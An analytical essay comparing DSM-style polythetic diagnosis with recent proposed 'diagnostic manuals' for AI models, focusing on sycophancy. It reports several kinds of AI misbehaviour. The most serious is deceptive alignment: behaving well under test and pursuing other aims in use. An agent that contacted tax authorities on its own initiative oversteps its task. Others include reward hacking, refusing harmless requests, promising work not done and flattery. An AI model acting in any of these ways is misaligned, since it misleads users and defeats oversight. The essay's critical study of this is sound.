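# Diagnosing AI models by symptom clusters: the DSM's polythetic method applied to model behaviour, and where it fails

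## What polythetic diagnosis is and why psychiatry adopted it

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's catalogue of mental disorders, and clinicians and researchers use it well beyond the United States. Since the third edition, in 1980, many of its diagnoses have required a minimum number of symptoms from a list, so two people can receive the same diagnosis with different symptoms. Taxonomists call such a class polythetic. In principle, researchers could label AI models the same way, counting behaviours instead of symptoms. These behaviours might include sycophancy (favouring a user's views or feelings over accuracy) and overconfidence (expressing more confidence than the answers warrant).

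### The rule for major depression

Under DSM-5, published in 2013, a major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, as a change from how the person functioned before. At least one must be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment. The 2022 text revision did not change these criteria, according to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint for clinicians. The following two invented patients both qualify.

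| Symptom | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | yes | no |
| Loss of interest or pleasure | no | yes |
| Change in weight or appetite | yes | no |
| Insomnia or hypersomnia | yes (insomnia) | yes (hypersomnia) |
| Visible agitation or slowing | yes | no |
| Fatigue | no | yes |
| Worthlessness or excessive guilt | yes | no |
| Poor concentration or indecision | no | yes |
| Recurrent thoughts of death or suicide | no | yes |

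Anna and Ben share only the sleep criterion, which Anna meets by sleeping too little and Ben by sleeping too much. Any two patients who each have five of the nine symptoms must share at least one (5 + 5 − 9 = 1). *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* (Dalgleish, Black and colleagues, 2020) gives the same minimum. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) gives a minimum of two because it mistakenly assumes that a patient needs both core symptoms. There are 227 combinations of the nine symptoms that satisfy the rule.

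The rule also has requirements that apply however many symptoms a patient has, and failing any one of them rules out the diagnosis. The symptoms must last at least two weeks and cause distress or impairment, the patient must never have had a manic episode, and the clinician must rule out a drug or another medical condition as the cause. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes* (2016) reproduces a further requirement from DSM-IV, under which symptoms after the loss of a loved one generally had to last more than two months, or be unusually severe, before they counted. DSM-5 dropped this clause and left the matter to clinical judgement. A recent widower might therefore have fallen outside the diagnosis in 2012 and inside it in 2014 with the same symptoms.

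### Monothetic and polythetic classes

Dictionary definitions are mostly monothetic: they give properties that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. A triangle is a polygon with three sides, and nothing else is a triangle. Morton Beckner, a philosopher of biology, described the alternative in 1959, in a passage that Hjørland (2006) reprints in *Monothetic / polythetic classification*. Take a list of properties and a group of individuals, such that:

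1. each individual has a large but unspecified number of the properties;
2. each property belongs to a large number of the individuals;
3. no property belongs to all of them.

In a simple example, four individuals have the properties ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Each individual has three of the four properties, each property belongs to three individuals, and no property is shared by all four. Open Measure, a reference site, calls a class "polythetic" if it meets the first two conditions and "fully polythetic" if it meets all three.

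Biologists took up the idea first. Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath made it part of numerical taxonomy, which groups organisms by overall similarity across many characters. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Classification methods*, credits the numerical taxonomists with exploring the distinction thoroughly. In anthropology, Needham (1982) argued in *Circumstantial Deliveries* that scholars were wrong to look for a feature common to every marriage or every descent group, because each case has most of the features but may lack a different one.

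Needham also pointed out that in a monothetic class, such as photons, whatever holds for one member holds for any other. This isn't guaranteed in a polythetic class, so a drug that lifts Anna's depression may do nothing for Ben's, even though they have the same diagnosis.

The DSM's version is stricter than Beckner's, because it fixes the number that Beckner left open. Write sᵢ = 1 if symptom i is present and sᵢ = 0 if it is absent. A k-of-n rule applies the label exactly when

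s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≥ k.

For depression, n is 9 and k is 5, with the extra condition s₁ + s₂ ≥ 1 for the core symptoms. If k equals n, the rule is monothetic. Beckner's third condition, that no one feature is shared by every member, describes an actual group. A k-of-n rule allows this but doesn't require it, so the rule would be the same even if every patient in some clinic reported low mood.

People often explain polythetic classes through Ludwig Wittgenstein's "family resemblance". The ideas are related, but a k-of-n diagnostic rule has a closed list of features and a sharp boundary, and family resemblance has neither. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein looked for something common to board games, card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses, and found only similarities that overlap and criss-cross. Nobody had drawn a boundary around the word "game", and speakers didn't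 need one. Because the list of relevant features is also open, a chain of cases can run from ABCD through BCDE, CDEF and DEFG to EFGH, which shares no features with ABCD. Under a rule that requires five symptoms from a fixed list, a patient with four doesn't qualify, however closely they resemble one who does. Patients who qualify can still have different combinations of symptoms.

J. P. Sutcliffe objected in the 1990s that polythetic classes make no sense, because if the members have no property in common, words like "class" and "membership" lose their meaning. This objection has some force against Beckner's unspecified version but less against the DSM, because depressed patients do share the property of having at least five of the nine symptoms. Wittgenstein dismissed a similar move as playing with words, and the shared property is thin, since it determines who is in the class but gives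 no reason to think that they have the same thing wrong with them.

People who classify things can sometimes improve on polythetic definitions if they know where those things came from. In 1991 the international committee that names viruses defined a species as a polythetic class of viruses that form a replicating lineage and occupy a particular ecological niche (quoted in *Are Viruses Taxonomic Units*). By 2014, when Peterson published *Defining viral species*, the official code required a species to be a monophyletic group, meaning one with a common ancestor. Peterson still complained that virologists settled particular species by tradition and popular opinion, but virologists could argue about ancestry, whereas psychiatrists had no equivalent basis for defining disorders.

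### From poor agreement to DSM-III

In the 1950s, few American psychiatrists were troubled by the lack of standard diagnostic criteria. Psychoanalysts ran nearly every university department, and they tended to regard diagnosis as unhelpful or even harmful to the patient. Studies from 1949 onward found that two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than chance. In 1953 the American Psychiatric Association held a three-day conference to plan research on treatments. By the end, participants admitted that nobody could judge whether the treatments worked, because the field had no standard criteria for diagnosis or outcome.

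Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, recalled in a short memoir, *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989), that clinicians in study after study in the 1960s could not agree on diagnoses, and that the descriptions in DSM-II were general and often vague. American and British psychiatrists also differed over who had schizophrenia. *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* places the worst of these problems in the 1970s, after studies comparing the two countries.

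A small group at Washington University in St. Louis had been working against the prevailing trend in psychiatry since the early 1950s. For a study of suicide in 1956–57, Eli Robins and a junior colleague wrote explicit criteria for each diagnosis, asked relatives and doctors the same questions from a printed booklet, and analysed the answers independently. They could also classify a case as "undiagnosed". The editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry* reluctantly accepted the paper but struck out nearly all the diagnostic terms, which Robins then restored in the footnotes and figure legends.

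In 1967 John Feighner, a trainee in the department, proposed an article reviewing the papers that every trainee had to read. The plan grew into about nine months of meetings in Robins's office, where six people went through the disorders one at a time and settled each change by consensus. The Feighner criteria appeared in January 1972 and covered 14 disorders. They listed the symptoms required for each diagnosis and, in many cases, the symptoms that ruled it out.

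To decide how many symptoms to require for depression, the group started from a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, which called for a statement of changed mood plus any six of ten further symptoms. Years later Cassidy, by then retired, told the psychiatrist Dennis Charney that he had chosen six because "it sounded about right."

The St. Louis group revised Cassidy's list. They dropped constipation, because most constipated people are not depressed. They added guilt, extended insomnia to cover sleeping too much, and merged poor appetite with weight loss. That left eight symptoms, and a definite diagnosis required five of them. There is no sign that they tested whether five worked better than four or six. They also ran no studies to test the six months of illness they required for schizophrenia, or the three symptom groups out of four they required for alcoholism.

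There was evidence behind many of the items, but hardly any behind the cut-offs. A large follow-up study from 1966 guided the list for antisocial personality, and symptoms that were more common among the sociopathic people in that study were more likely to be included. For alcoholism, the researchers reviewed 96 diagnosed cases and cut the questions on how much and how often people drank, because leaving them out didn't change the diagnosis. The choice of compulsory symptoms could be as much a matter of opinion as the cut-offs. According to *The structure of mania*, the Feighner criteria and their successors gave priority to elevated or irritable mood by expert consensus, although clinicians had previously been able to diagnose mania without elevated mood.

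Spitzer brought the method into the DSM. He, Robins and the psychologist Jean Endicott expanded the Feighner criteria into the Research Diagnostic Criteria of 1975, and found considerably better diagnostic agreement than earlier studies had reported. Spitzer then persuaded the DSM-III task force to use explicit criteria throughout the manual. Only one member objected, wanting the criteria used only for research. When DSM-III came out in 1980, almost all of its more than 200 disorders had explicit criteria.

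### Why count symptoms

Explicit criteria need not be polythetic, but the St. Louis group chose not to make every item on its checklists compulsory. Samuel Guze, one of the group's six members, explained why a few years later: psychiatric disorders rarely have a single identifying feature, and patients with the same disorder share a good proportion of their symptoms without all having any one of them. Counting symptoms, rather than requiring a particular one, lets a doctor recognise depression in a patient who does not feel sad. Biologists also moved away from definitions based on essential features. Kendler (2009), in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, recounts that experts at first defined species by a few such features chosen in advance, an approach that taxonomists later rejected.

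A polythetic rule also tolerates some mistakes. Suppose a patient has seven of the nine symptoms, and the clinician notices each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If the diagnosis required all seven, the clinician would make it 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If any five are enough, and setting aside the clause about core symptoms, the clinician would make it 97% of the time. This helps only patients who have more symptoms than the diagnosis requires. Someone with exactly five is diagnosed 59% of the time, and someone with four can be wrongly diagnosed if the clinician records one extra symptom by mistake.

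Written criteria also make diagnoses easier to check. When two psychiatrists disagree about a patient under a vague description, they can only compare impressions. Under the DSM, they can compare their answers on each of the nine criteria for major depression and may find that they disagree about, say, whether the patient's restlessness was visible to others. Because the criteria are written down and can be checked separately, researchers can also revise them. These benefits depend on people using the criteria, and *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* reports that everyday clinical practice uses neither the checklists nor the structured interviews that researchers rely on.

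The manual's writers knew that polythetic criteria would make patients with the same diagnosis less alike. Psychiatric Times' *Catching the Right Fish* presents this variation as a feature of the design, with exclusion criteria to limit who qualifies. The introduction to DSM-IV warned clinicians to expect people with the same diagnosis to differ even in its defining features, and to treat diagnoses in borderline cases as probable rather than certain.

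### Reliability before validity

Reliability is the extent to which independent or repeated assessments of the same thing agree. Validity is the extent to which a label picks out something real that helps to explain, predict or treat. A label can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, sorting patients by month of birth would be almost perfectly reliable but medically useless.

The DSM-III task force wanted its categories to be both reliable and valid, and it pursued reliability first, partly because validity is hard to test without it. If two hospitals cannot agree on who has schizophrenia, a study of its course at one means little at the other. The task force also had very little evidence for validating its categories. Montero-Espinoza describes validation as a step it postponed for lack of information, in the hope that better reliability would lead to it. Because psychiatrists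 disagreed deeply about causes, criteria that mentioned none were the most likely to be widely accepted. The St. Louis group had already made it a principle to leave causes out, as *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* recounts.

In 1970 Robins and Guze listed five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis: a clear clinical description, laboratory findings, separation from other disorders, a consistent course at follow-up, and a tendency to run in families. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) pointed out that the list depends on the assumption that disorders are separate things. Finding the same illness among a patient's relatives, for example, is as consistent with a smooth gradation of severity as with a distinct disease. They wanted a diagnosis defined by its symptoms to be separated from its neighbours,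 or from normality, by a "zone of rarity" where few patients fall.

Most attempts to find such gaps had failed by then. Kendell and Jablensky were cautious about what this implied because they thought researchers had mostly not yet done the right studies. Seventeen years later, Dalgleish and colleagues considered the evidence for continuous dimensions overwhelming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) calls the failure to formulate valid categories "conspicuous". The hope that validity would follow from reliability therefore looks mistaken, at least for most of the manual.

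Kendell and Jablensky separate validity from utility, and they still consider many diagnoses highly useful because these provide information about outcome and response to treatment, whether or not a natural boundary separates the disorder from others. They worried about reification. Once a category has an official name and a precise definition, people start to treat it as a thing that explains the symptoms, even though it was defined only by those symptoms.

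### What the method would need for AI models

Diagnosing AI models this way would first require a list of behaviours. The list would have to exclude behaviours that nearly every model shows, because they can't distinguish one model from another. Constipation illustrates this problem among psychiatric symptoms. Each behaviour would then need a test. Psychiatrists use an interview and the patient's own account, while a tester of models would use prompts and a scoring scheme. These produce a rate, so the tester would have to decide whether, for example, flattery in 12% of conversations counts as sycophancy. Finally, the tester would have to set a threshold for how many behaviours a diagnosis requires. They could choose it the way Cassidy did, but that is harder to justify when they can run the same model thousands of times.

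The remaining decision is what exactly receives the diagnosis, a question that hardly arises with people. Anna is the same person throughout her two weeks. Users meet an AI model in a particular configuration, which includes its version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, memory and sampling settings, and any of these may alter what it does. We could diagnose one configuration or the underlying model across many configurations, and the evidence needed would differ. The parts of the depression rule that involve no counting also need counterparts. "A change from previous functioning" requires a baseline, perhaps an earlier version of the model. Distress or impairment might become harm to users. The DSM excludes patients whose low mood comes from a medication, and a model that flatters because its operator instructed it to is a similar case.

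## The diagnostic manuals already written for AI models

Since August 2025, researchers have published at least four systems for diagnosing AI models. All four borrow psychiatry's vocabulary and much of the DSM's format, but they make far less use of its counting rule.

*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed psychopathology as a framework for AI safety before today's chatbots existed, and pointed to the DSM as a comprehensive guide to assessment. It listed four common marks of a disorder: deviance from the norm, distress, dysfunction, and danger to oneself or others. Distress is hard to apply to a machine, and later authors mostly replaced it with harm to users.

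The software testers James Bach and Michael Bolton published a more modest list of 20 "syndromes" of language models on Bolton's website, DevelopSense. Each has a line or two of description and no diagnostic criteria. The list is meant as a set of reminders for testers, and it goes out of date. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Bach and Bolton deleted "Blindness", the inability to read pictures, because models could now read them.

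### How the authors built them

Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published *Psychopathia Machinalis* in August 2025. They started from failures that AI researchers had already named, such as hallucination (fluent but false statements) and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). They then collected public reports of strange AI behaviour, sorted them into themes, matched the themes to human disorders, and revised the categories to reduce overlap. This produced 32 dysfunctions on seven axes. Seven of the dysfunctions concern a model's account of itself, but only two come under "alignment", one of which is their version of sycophancy. Each dysfunction has an English name, a mock-Latin name and a presumed level of risk.

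Watson and Hessami included a dysfunction only if it was persistent, significantly damaged the system's function or alignment, and had a plausible cause specific to AI. The last requirement reverses DSM-III's policy of leaving causes out. They apply their requirements loosely. They define a pathology as something that goes beyond simple bugs, but they include Cross-Session Context Shunting, in which one user's conversation leaks into another's, and their table gives its origin as an implementation bug. Their example is a ChatGPT incident in March 2023 caused by a caching fault.

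The evidence is thinnest for the most dramatic entries. In the dysfunction called Übermenschal Ascendancy, an AI invents new values and discards human constraints as obsolete. The example is an agent that, while doing tax research, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces. Many of the other examples come from blogs, Reddit and press stories. Watson and Hessami say that the matching of examples to dysfunctions is interpretive and not a definitive diagnosis.

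The second manual came from medicine. In October 2025, Kato, Komura and colleagues proposed in *Medicine for artificial intelligence* that engineers screen AI systems for diseases, diagnose and treat them, and follow up. Three of the four authors belong to the University of Tokyo's medical faculty. As a proof of concept, they wrote the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of AI Disorders*, or DSA-1, using cases from incident databases, academic papers and the media. DSA-1's *Full Classification Overview* lists 45 disorders in nine chapters. Several of the names add a clinical word to a familiar engineering problem, such as Overfitting Syndrome, Catastrophic Forgetting Disorder and System-Prompt Leakage Disorder.

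DSA-1 grades severity by harm to humans on a four-point scale, and the lowest grade is no identifiable harm. A model can therefore have a disorder that hurts nobody, whereas the DSM requires distress or impairment for major depression.

Some of the diagnoses add little to the observation. One report in DSA-1's *Case Studies* concerns a Google image classifier that labelled a photograph of a cat "guacamole" after someone added noise too faint for a person to see. The diagnosis is Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder, and the first reason given is that imperceptible changes disrupted the classification. According to DSA-1's *Chapter A*, a system meets the criteria if its vulnerability can be quantified, for example by the success rate of attacks. The entry sets no minimum rate, so on a literal reading almost any image classifier would qualify.

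The other two schemes are the work of Jihoon Jeong, a physician at a South Korean science institute, who published both in March 2026. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, lays out a whole discipline with 15 branches, from model anatomy to model therapeutics. The central distinction is between a model's Core, meaning the weights it learned in training, and its Shell, meaning its instructions, memory and surroundings. Jeong defines five core syndromes:

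- Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, in which instructions pull against trained dispositions;
- Cogitative Cascade Disorder, a sudden collapse under strain;
- Deceptive Alignment Syndrome, in which a model behaves well when tested and pursues other aims in use;
- Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder;
- Canalization Rigidity Disorder, an inability to adapt to context.

Jeong acknowledges that this work is early, and had applied the criteria to only one case report. The report covered Mistral 7B, a small open model. In a simulated survival experiment, its agents survived 95% of the time under one persona and 15% under another. Jeong first called this a disorder, then reclassified it as a trait because the finding came from a stress test rather than ordinary use. Jeong still presents Mistral as the index case of Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome. The prototype for Canalization Rigidity Disorder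 is Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model whose rigidity Jeong considers functional. Two of the five syndromes are therefore illustrated by models that, on Jeong's own account, do not have a disorder.

In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) adapts the medical case report for AI models. An investigator fills in 13 sections, including the presenting concern, the examination findings, alternative diagnoses and the model's own view. Jeong supplies 20 cases, grouped by presumed mechanism. Eight come from experiments, four from published sources, and eight from a single AI agent, Hazel_OC, which posted analyses of its own behaviour on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Jeong acknowledges that it is unclear how accurate the agent is and how much a human helped to design its self-studies.

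Clinicians using the DSM apply existing criteria to patients. In M-CARE, an investigator can name a new condition and write its criteria in the same report as the case that prompted them. For example, Hazel_OC reported receiving 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, asking no clarifying questions and interpreting only 54% correctly. Jeong derived Clarification Aversion Syndrome from this account. Criteria written this way always fit the original case, so testing them requires another case.

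In the case with the strongest evidence, Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In ten matches without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds. In ten more, Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and win and the other to be careful and never lose, and cooperation fell to about 20%. The experiment shows that instructions can reverse a model's default behaviour, but it's odd to count this as a disorder of the model when the instructions explain it, much as a medication can explain low mood.

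### Four descriptions of sycophancy

All four schemes cover sycophancy but describe it differently. Watson and Hessami call it Parasitic Hyperempathy, and their summary table defines it partly as "prioritizing perceived comfort over accuracy or task success". They attribute it to ratings that give too much weight to niceness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They rate the risk as low and expect better-balanced rewards to fix the problem.

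The example fits the definition poorly. It comes from a *New York Times* article about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which expressed exaggerated emotional attachment to a user in February 2023. Declaring feelings for a user is different from telling them that a weak argument is strong. The article also supplies the examples for two other dysfunctions, mistaking role-play for reality and a model's disaffection with its own purpose.

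DSA-1's *Chapter F* comes closest to a usable procedure. Its entry for Pathological Sycophancy Disorder gives two tests. The tester can make a false claim, such as that the Earth is flat, and see whether the model agrees, or object to one of the model's answers and see whether the model abandons it. The diagnosis applies if the model "systematically alters its responses to match user opinions". The entry doesn't define "systematically", so two testers could see a model give way in three trials out of twenty and reach opposite conclusions.

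Bach and Bolton instead define sycophancy as obsequious text and effusive apology. They list a separate syndrome, Capriciousness, for a model that changes its answer as soon as the user shows any concern. DSA-1's second test would therefore detect what they call Capriciousness, and a model could pass both DSA-1 tests while flattering every user.

Jeong's Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder is broader than any of these. It runs from mild agreement, through more serious efforts to please the user, to active deception, and Jeong describes it as progressive. In medicine, a progressive disorder tends to get worse, so the label implies that a model that flatters today is at risk of deceiving people later. In support, Jeong cites the finding that sycophancy comes in degrees. That is a reason to measure it on a scale, but it doesn't show that the mild form leads to deception. If the two turned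 out to be unrelated, the disorder would group a common annoyance with a serious danger.

M-CARE has two sycophancy cases. One concerns several language models that agreed with incorrect medical diagnoses, which Jeong summarises as "Won't disagree". The other is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days, after users complained that the model gave hollow flattery and endorsed false statements. Jeong places the fault in the Core, since the update changed the model itself and the standard instructions were not to blame. Jeong also calls the condition iatrogenic, meaning caused by treatment, because OpenAI intended the extra training as an improvement. This is a useful way to set out an incident, but OpenAI had found and reversed the problem before anyone wrote the case report.

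The GPT-4o update would probably qualify under every scheme. The schemes would give different results for a milder case, such as a writing assistant that praises every poem it sees, however bad, but never accepts a false factual claim or drops a correct answer.

| Scheme | Name for sycophancy | What earns the label | The poem-praising assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | Parasitic Hyperempathy | Putting the user's comfort before accuracy or the task | Probably qualifies |
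| DSA-1 | Pathological Sycophancy Disorder | Affirming false claims or yielding to objections | Passes both tests, but has one of the listed symptoms |
| Jeong, *Model Medicine* | Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder | Required features plus measurable impairment | Perhaps at the mild end, if the praise does measurable damage |
| Jeong, *M-CARE* | Two cases, one medical and one about GPT-4o | An investigator's written formulation | Depends on the investigator |

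### Format, vocabulary and counting

Apart from the two tests, DSA-1's sycophancy entry lists four symptoms: having no stable position, praising or attacking a political ideology depending on the user's politics, praising dubious statements, and saying false things in order to agree. The entry sets no threshold for how many of these a model must show, and nothing else in it connects them to the diagnosis.

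Requiring a minimum number of sycophancy symptoms, say two out of four, would achieve little. All four are ways of agreeing too readily, so a model that shows one will often show the others. Counting symptoms has some value for depression because the criteria cover mood, sleep, appetite, movement and concentration, and a person can have problems with some of these but not others. The sycophancy entry amounts to one behaviour described several times, so measuring how often a model does it is more informative than counting symptoms.

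DSA-1's *Diagnostic Flowcharts and Decision Trees* moves further from the DSM's method. In the flowchart for perception disorders, the user first asks whether the system's output is abnormal, and then whether minor noise or adversarial prompting badly distorts it. If so, the diagnosis is Adversarial Susceptibility Disorder, and that branch ends. If not, the user asks whether the system takes figures of speech literally. One "yes" is enough for a diagnosis, and a system with both problems receives only the first label unless the user goes back and continues. Under the DSM, a patient can meet the criteria for several disorders at once, which is called comorbidity.

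*Model Medicine* has the most DSM-like format. Jeong credits DSM-III for the structure of the criteria, which list required features, supporting features, exclusions and functional impairment, followed by severity and alternative diagnoses. All the required features must be present, so the core of each syndrome is monothetic. Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, for example, requires instructions that diverge from the model's dispositions, inconsistent internal reasoning, and unequal compliance with different types of instruction. Supporting features make the diagnosis more certain, but no number of them can replace a missing required feature.

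Jeong's rule for turning a trait into a disorder is also monothetic. A behavioural trait becomes a disorder only if it is pervasive, is inflexible, impairs the model's performance and causes harm. A model that meets three of these four conditions gets a "vulnerability note". Jeong says that this follows the DSM-5 criteria for personality disorders, but it keeps only the general requirement that a disorder be inflexible, pervasive and damaging. DSM-5 also requires a minimum number of features of the particular disorder, such as five out of nine for borderline personality disorder, and Jeong's rule leaves this out.

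*Psychopathia Machinalis* gives each dysfunction a "core symptom cluster" of about a line and leaves the detailed criteria to a supplementary file. Some clusters contain several items, such as needless reasoning loops, excessive safety checks and paralysis by analysis for Obsessive-Computational Disorder. The article sets no minimum number of items that a model must show. In its small study of agreement between raters, participants chose the best of three names for a short description of an incident, so they matched cases to labels without counting symptoms.

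M-CARE has no counting rule either. It borrows the system of separate axes that DSM-III introduced and psychiatry gave up with DSM-5. Jeong defends this choice by arguing that AI assessment is at an earlier stage and that fixed axes discourage premature simplification. Yet M-CARE also contains the best candidate for a polythetic diagnosis. Four of its conditions come from a single agent, Hazel_OC: failing to ask for clarification, finishing tasks it should have abandoned, promising work it doesn't do, and sounding equally confident whether or not it has grounds. Jeong concedes that these may be facets of one behavioural profile. A DSM committee might have made them four criteria for a single disorder and required, say, any three. Deciding between one disorder and four would take data from many agents.

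*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the DSM's symptoms to train a model to behave as if it were depressed. For each scenario, a program picked one DSM-5 criterion at random, such as anhedonia (loss of pleasure), and added its definition to the instructions for generating an example. In one example, a character invited to a party stays at home for fear of bringing everyone down. The depression set has 1,000 examples covering six types of symptom. The paper used the criteria to produce behaviour, not to reach a diagnosis by counting them.

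The four schemes use the DSM's vocabulary and large parts of its format, but their published texts on sycophancy do not use its counting rule. This need not be a fault, because most of their entries describe a single failure. But it means the existence of these manuals is not evidence that polythetic diagnosis works on AI models.

### Do clinical names mislead?

The clinical names in these manuals suggest known illnesses. Someone who hears from a doctor that a friend has depression can guess from the name roughly how the friend feels, how long it may last and what might help. Watson and Hessami use "Existential Anxiety" for a model that produces expressions of fear or reluctance about being shut down, and the name implies a state of mind behind those expressions. Kendell and Jablensky's worry about reification applies more strongly here, because people already know the condition in humans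 and can assume the model shares its other features.

Watson and Hessami say their framework is "analogical, not literal" and that machines, as far as anyone can tell, do not suffer from mental illness. They defend the analogy mainly as a shared vocabulary, because researchers, developers and policymakers need to discuss complicated failures with one another and most people have some grasp of psychological terms. They add that psychiatry has centuries of practice in recognising patterns of maladaptive behaviour, which might help people anticipate failures in future systems.

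Press coverage has not always preserved the analogy. Live Science did, reporting that rogue AI behaviour resembles human psychopathology and that the taxonomy should help people in many fields understand the risks. El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper, presented the same paper as a discovery that AIs can have mental illnesses and even go mad. Because the vocabulary was chosen to be intuitive to outsiders, it will reach people who never see the disclaimer.

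Kato and colleagues make it the first principle of DSA-1's *Glossary of Terms* that AI can have diseases, rather than relying on a disclaimer. The glossary defines a disease as an objectively classifiable anomaly or abnormal behaviour in AI. This makes the principle true almost by definition, since AI systems do behave abnormally and people can classify how. But "disease" normally implies more than this, and the definition doesn't support the extra meaning.

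Jeong gives the most ambitious defence, arguing that the approach rests on a structure medicine and AI engineering share, not on an analogy between them. A doctor cannot see a patient's liver at work, so she observes outward signs, orders tests that reveal something of the inside, compares the results with known conditions, treats the patient and watches what happens. An engineer cannot directly see why a model makes things up, and must go through the same steps. Medicine has spent centuries refining this method, so Jeong thinks it wasteful to build a new one from scratch. Jeong adds that researchers who study model internals, safety, benchmarks and deployment lack a common language, and that medicine offers a framework with a place for each of these fields.

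This is a good argument for adopting some of medicine's habits when investigating AI failures, such as recording the circumstances, considering other explanations and checking whether a remedy worked. It's a weaker argument for the diagnostic names, since investigators can do all of this without calling a model deluded. M-CARE's "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback" describes a model with a merchant persona that kept to its role through 540 contradictory signals, and Jeong has to explain that the term doesn't mean delusion in the psychiatric sense. Engineers have long used an alternative, fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Watson and Hessami considered fault trees but preferred psychopathology because it deals with persistent patterns of behaviour in complex systems.

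Engineers with access to a model's weights can record all of its internal states, though these are hard to interpret, and can copy the model exactly and run it again. No doctor can do this with a patient. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, base their standard of evidence on this advantage. To show that an experience changed a model, they would compare the model with an identical copy that didn't have the experience.

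Schulz and Scheuber's paper, published in November 2026, also shows how easily a clinical label can go beyond the evidence. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose into the range for high anxiety after it read an account of a traumatic event, and fell part of the way back after a relaxation text. GPT-4 could have produced these scores, which resemble anxiety followed by relief, by continuing patterns it had learned from human writing, including descriptions of how people respond to trauma and relaxation. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

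They compare the problem with amphetamine psychosis. In 1958 the psychiatrist Connell described 42 patients with amphetamine-induced symptoms indistinguishable from those of paranoid schizophrenia. The resemblance made the drug-induced state only a candidate model of schizophrenia. Researchers took the model seriously when they found that the same medicines relieved both conditions.

Schulz and Scheuber criticise the claim that a machine can teach us about human illness, but the four schemes mostly don't make that claim. Sycophancy is also less open to the criticism than anxiety, because a tester can observe that a model endorsed a false statement without deciding what, if anything, it felt. The criticism does apply when an author uses a human disorder to choose a remedy. Watson and Hessami propose machine versions of several psychotherapies. In their version of cognitive behavioural therapy,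 engineers detect contradictions in a model's written reasoning and train the model on corrected versions. This may well work, but the therapy's success with depressed people is no reason to expect it to.

Bach and Bolton admit that their labels sound anthropomorphic, and offer them partly as a retort to enthusiasts who say that language models behave just like humans. Most of the labels are at least ordinary words for conduct, such as "negligence" and "arrogance", which nobody will mistake for medical findings. DSA-1 could use ordinary words too, with little loss of meaning. Its "Inappropriate Refusal Syndrome" describes a model that turns down harmless requests, and "inappropriate refusal" would describe that equally well.

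## Defining and measuring a single behaviour as a symptom

A clinician can ask a patient whether she sleeps badly, but a tester who wants to know whether a model is sycophantic has to decide which behaviours the word covers, write prompts that would bring them out, score the answers, calculate how often the behaviours occur, and choose the rate at which the symptom counts as present. DSA-1's chapter on *Social Interaction & Communication Disorders* describes the behaviour and suggests prompts, but gives no rate, no cut-off and no minimum duration or harm. In its rebuttal test, a model that gives way because its first answer was wrong would look as sycophantic as one that abandons a correct answer.

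### Which behaviours count

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers had used "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. It sorted them by what the model favours and how openly it does so. A model can favour the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), either explicitly or implicitly through tone, framing and omission. The table gives an example of each kind and the number of papers that covered it. Some papers covered several kinds.

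| What the model favours | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | Drops a correct answer when the user objects (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion | Adopts the user's moral stance (30) | Leaves out the evidence against the user's view (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises poor work (12) | Quietly lowers its standards (1) |
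| The user's feelings | Endorses a reaction whether or not it is warranted (11) | Avoids feedback that might upset the user (5) |

Most of the research is therefore about models that give in to users on factual questions. The assistant that praises every poem belongs in the third row, which has far fewer papers, and a good score in the first row is weak evidence about how a model behaves in the third. There is also evidence that agreement and praise are distinct inside models.

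Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, all with a relevant publication, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the researchers disagreed about what it is. Unwarranted praise received an average rating of 1.74. Explicit ways of favouring the person averaged 1.15, while implicit ways averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Explicit and implicit ways of favouring the person's positions had similar averages, 1.13 and 1.20.

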